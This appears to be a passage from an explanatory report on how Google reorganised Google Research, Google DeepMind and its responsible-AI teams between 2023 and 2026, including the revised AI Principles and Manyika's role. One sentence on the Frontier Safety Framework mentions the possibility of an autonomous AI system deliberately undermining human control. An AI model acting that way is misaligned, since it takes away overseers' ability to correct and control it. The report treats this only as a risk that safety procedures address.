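Like Alphabet's annual report, the memo shows that Google Research still had some model builders, but Pichai did not name their teams or say how many people were involved. He also wrote that the original merger had brought in "other researchers" working on general AI, though in 2023 he had mentioned only Brain and DeepMind.

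Reuters' *Google consolidates its DeepMind and Research teams amid AI push* (2024) relied on Google's own post for the changes, so it does not independently confirm Google's reasons for them. The reason about computing power is still plausible. Dean had made the same argument in his memo about Brain and DeepMind, and it applied equally to any large models Google Research was still training.

Pichai did not define "building models" in the memo, so it is unclear whether the term covers projects such as Med-PaLM 2. A health team that adapts an existing model to medicine does some training, but far less than the team that made the original. If Google counted only the original training as model building, health researchers could continue this work under Manyika.

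Manyika lost teams to a product division as well as to Google DeepMind. The computational photography and on-device intelligence teams moved to Platforms & Devices, which combined Google's hardware group with the teams behind Android, Chrome and Photos under Rick Osterloh. Computational photography uses software to improve pictures from a phone's small camera, and on-device intelligence runs AI on the phone instead of in a data centre. Both are closely tied to products, so Google had a practical reason to put them with the people making those products.

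### What Google Research kept, and Yossi Matias's role

Pichai gave Google Research three areas:

- computing systems, including quantum computing
- foundational machine learning and algorithms
- applied science and society

Health and climate, which Pichai had listed separately in 2023, presumably belong to the third. He no longer named privacy and security, but he didn't announce that they were moving either. Machine learning was a more significant addition. Pichai had not mentioned it among the fields Google Research kept in 2023, but Google Research now had explicit permission to study it, even as it was losing its model builders.

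Methods and models are hard to separate in practice. A researcher at Google Research can invent a new kind of network and test it on a small scale, but would probably need help from Google DeepMind, which trains models the size of Gemini, to find out whether it improves a model that large. Pichai wrote that the two organisations would continue to collaborate, but did not explain how they would share computing power.

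Matias became Google Research's "dedicated leader", reporting to Manyika. This put the head of Google Research one level further from the chief executive than Dean had been, but Matias had no other department to run, while Manyika also had Labs and Technology & Society. Pichai didn't say who had run Google Research day to day in the year before Matias's appointment, or whether Matias was already doing much of the job.

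### Where the Responsible AI teams went

In April 2023 Pichai gave Brain to Hassabis but left the Responsible AI teams with Manyika. For a year, those teams reported to an executive who did not run Google's main model-building unit. Dean had previously been in charge of both Brain and responsible AI, including during Google's dispute with Gebru and Mitchell.

Google also had a small Responsible Innovation team, known as RESIN, in its global affairs division. The team reviewed individual projects against the AI Principles, the company's rules for developing and using AI. By early 2024 it had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it, four people familiar with the changes said in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

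In the April memo, Pichai moved the Responsible AI teams to Google DeepMind. He also wrote that Google had recently moved "other responsibility teams" into its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in testing. He did not name those teams, so it is unclear whether RESIN was among them.

Pichai argued that the move would make accountability clearer and improve the feedback between models, products and users. A good practical reason for the move is that researchers who can examine a model during training have time to ask for changes, whereas a separate department may first see it when it is finished and has a launch date.

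The drawback is that the reporting lines create a conflict of interest, which Pichai did not discuss. In Google DeepMind, the teams ultimately answered to Hassabis, who was also responsible for producing Gemini. Anyone who wanted to delay a model for safety reasons would be working for the head of the unit that had built it. Hassabis may have followed such advice, but his department had more to lose from a delay than Manyika's did.

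By 2026 Google DeepMind also approved its own models for release, through its Launch Review forum, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), the company's annual account of its responsible AI work. Products built on the models go through other reviews, some run centrally. For Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access and obtained assessments from independent evaluators, including Apollo Research. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, which makes recommendations about the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence.

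#### The move to global affairs in 2026

In August 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was about to move a 90-person "AI responsibility" team from Google DeepMind to global affairs, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* summarises the report, which drew on an internal email and message-board discussions. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying the psychological effects of chatbots.

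DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) gives a similar account and dates the move to early September. It may well be based on the same newspaper report, so it adds little independent support.

Some members of the team feared they would lose independence and access to the work of Gemini's developers. Without that access, they might not know which questions to ask. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, some asked to transfer to research teams staying in Google DeepMind, and Google refused. The company denied that its safety programmes would suffer, saying that many teams across Google worked on safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products.

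The staff's worry about access resembles Pichai's own argument in 2024 that responsibility teams should be near the people who build models. Google now wanted to bring the responsibility teams closer to each other instead. Moving the team removed one conflict of interest, because it would no longer answer to the head of Google DeepMind. But it would answer to a division whose job includes persuading governments to accept Google's views, which might also make unwelcome findings about Gemini awkward.

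It is unclear whether the 90 people include any who moved from Google Research in 2024. Google DeepMind kept some of its safety researchers. Google did not give Manyika the teams it was moving in either 2024 or 2026, although his division, like global affairs, deals with governments and the public.

### Manyika's public role in AI responsibility

Manyika continued to speak for Google on responsible AI after the teams left. On 4 February 2025, Manyika and Hassabis (2025) announced in *Responsible AI* a new version of the AI Principles that Google first published in 2018.

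The main change was to what Google ruled out. Its earlier principles, in a version still used in February 2024 (Google, 2024), were meant to "establish specific application areas we will not pursue", including weapons, and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. The new version has three broad commitments: to innovate boldly, to develop and deploy AI responsibly, and to make progress together with others.

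Google replaced the list with a promise to assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It also said its work would stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Manyika and Hassabis did not mention the list's removal in the post.

A list of forbidden uses is easier to enforce than a promise to weigh benefits against risks. Previously, an employee who objected to a weapons project could point to the rule against it. Under the new principles, the employee would have to show that Google had weighed the project wrongly, probably without seeing all the information managers had used. The new principles give Google more flexibility, since a fixed list can also exclude projects that most people would consider harmless or useful.

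Manyika and Hassabis justified the revision by pointing to how widely people now used AI and to a global competition for leadership in it. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They said Google would also consider whether a project needed custom research or could use widely available technology, but not which it would treat more leniently.

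The same post introduced an update to the Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for identifying and limiting severe risks from the most advanced models. The update covered security against model theft, misuse after release, and the possibility that an autonomous system might deliberately undermine human control. Google applied the framework through Google DeepMind's safety and governance processes, so Manyika was helping to present rules that another executive's unit would put into practice.

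A year later, two other people introduced Google's annual report, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Richardson signed as vice president of Trust & Safety, and King as vice president of responsibility at Google DeepMind. Google had moved its responsibility teams to Trust & Safety and Google DeepMind by April 2024. The change of names is weak evidence on its own, since companies choose signatories for many reasons, but it is consistent with where the work was then being done.

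Manyika still discusses regulation in public. *'We Think This Technology Is Too Important Not to Regulate'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports a Bloomberg interview in which he called for industry, government and society to share responsibility for overseeing AI. He also said that companies should not develop new capabilities faster than they can manage the risks, and that he expected many more jobs to change than to disappear. Google hired him in 2022 to do much the same work, before he ran any laboratories.

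### Manyika's division in 2025 and 2026

According to his XPRIZE biography, Manyika oversees two smaller groups alongside Google Research and Google Labs: Google Learning, which works on education, and Google Sustainability. The biography doesn't list when he took them over or how many people they have.

Manyika's title still includes Technology & Society, and some of his work clearly belongs to it. For example, Google's author page for him features the AI for the Economy Forum, an event in Washington that carries the logo of the research group MIT FutureTech.

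Google added "Labs" to Manyika's title between January 2024, when he signed an article without it, and February 2025, when it appeared in his byline on the AI Principles post.

#### AI co-scientist, a joint project

Google Research and Google DeepMind still work together on science. In February 2025, Google announced AI co-scientist, a system that helps researchers come up with hypotheses. Teams from both organisations and Google's cloud division developed it together.

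A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Several AI agents, all built on Gemini 2.0, then divide the work. One proposes hypotheses, another criticises them, and a third compares them in a kind of tournament. Other agents combine and improve the strongest ideas, and the process repeats. The scientist can add suggestions during the process and has to test the resulting hypotheses in the laboratory.

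As with Med-PaLM 2, Google DeepMind is responsible for the underlying model, but researchers in Manyika's division can use it for ambitious work without training their own from scratch.

Google presents such work as a shared achievement. The foreword to its 2026 report puts Google Research's flood forecasting in the same sentence as Google DeepMind's research on the human genome. In an article they wrote together for Fortune that February, Manyika and Hassabis (2026) called using AI to speed up science "a defining goal for both of us". The article doesn't prove that their staff cooperate well, but AI co-scientist is a concrete example of cooperation.

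### Has anything changed since August 2026?

Google does not appear to have announced any change to Manyika's division since the leadership changes at Google DeepMind in August 2026. In 2024 Pichai wrote that Manyika and Hassabis would "keep working as closely as they always have", but Kavukcuoglu now runs Google DeepMind. Manyika therefore has to settle practical questions, such as access to models, with Kavukcuoglu instead of Hassabis.

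The position of Google Labs is a little less certain. In their August memos, Pichai and Hassabis both mentioned a "Josh" among Google DeepMind's leaders, presumably Josh Woodward, who took charge of the Gemini app in 2025 while also running Google Labs. If he still has both jobs, he works for Kavukcuoglu on the app and for Manyika on Labs. Neither memo mentioned Labs, so neither is evidence that Google has moved it.

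Manyika's title also does little to clarify the current division of work. Scientific American included "labs" when it interviewed him in June 2026, but Kanchwala left it out in October and called him senior vice president of "Research, Technology & Society". The newspaper most likely used his old title or shortened the current one. In November Google (2026) still listed Google Research and Google Labs separately from Google DeepMind on its news site, but these are article headings and do not show who reports to whom.

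Manyika was still presenting the company's research that autumn. On 15 September he published *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (Manyika, 2026), a post about the uses of AI that Google filed under Google Research. A week later he spoke about disease diagnosis and translation at an event that Semafor covered in *Global South more optimistic about AI than the US, Google exec says* (Capelouto, 2026). His examples included tuberculosis diagnostics that Google had tested in Zambia and India, and a system that had reportedly forecast Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo with 83% accuracy. Kanchwala repeats the figure but does not explain how Google measured it.
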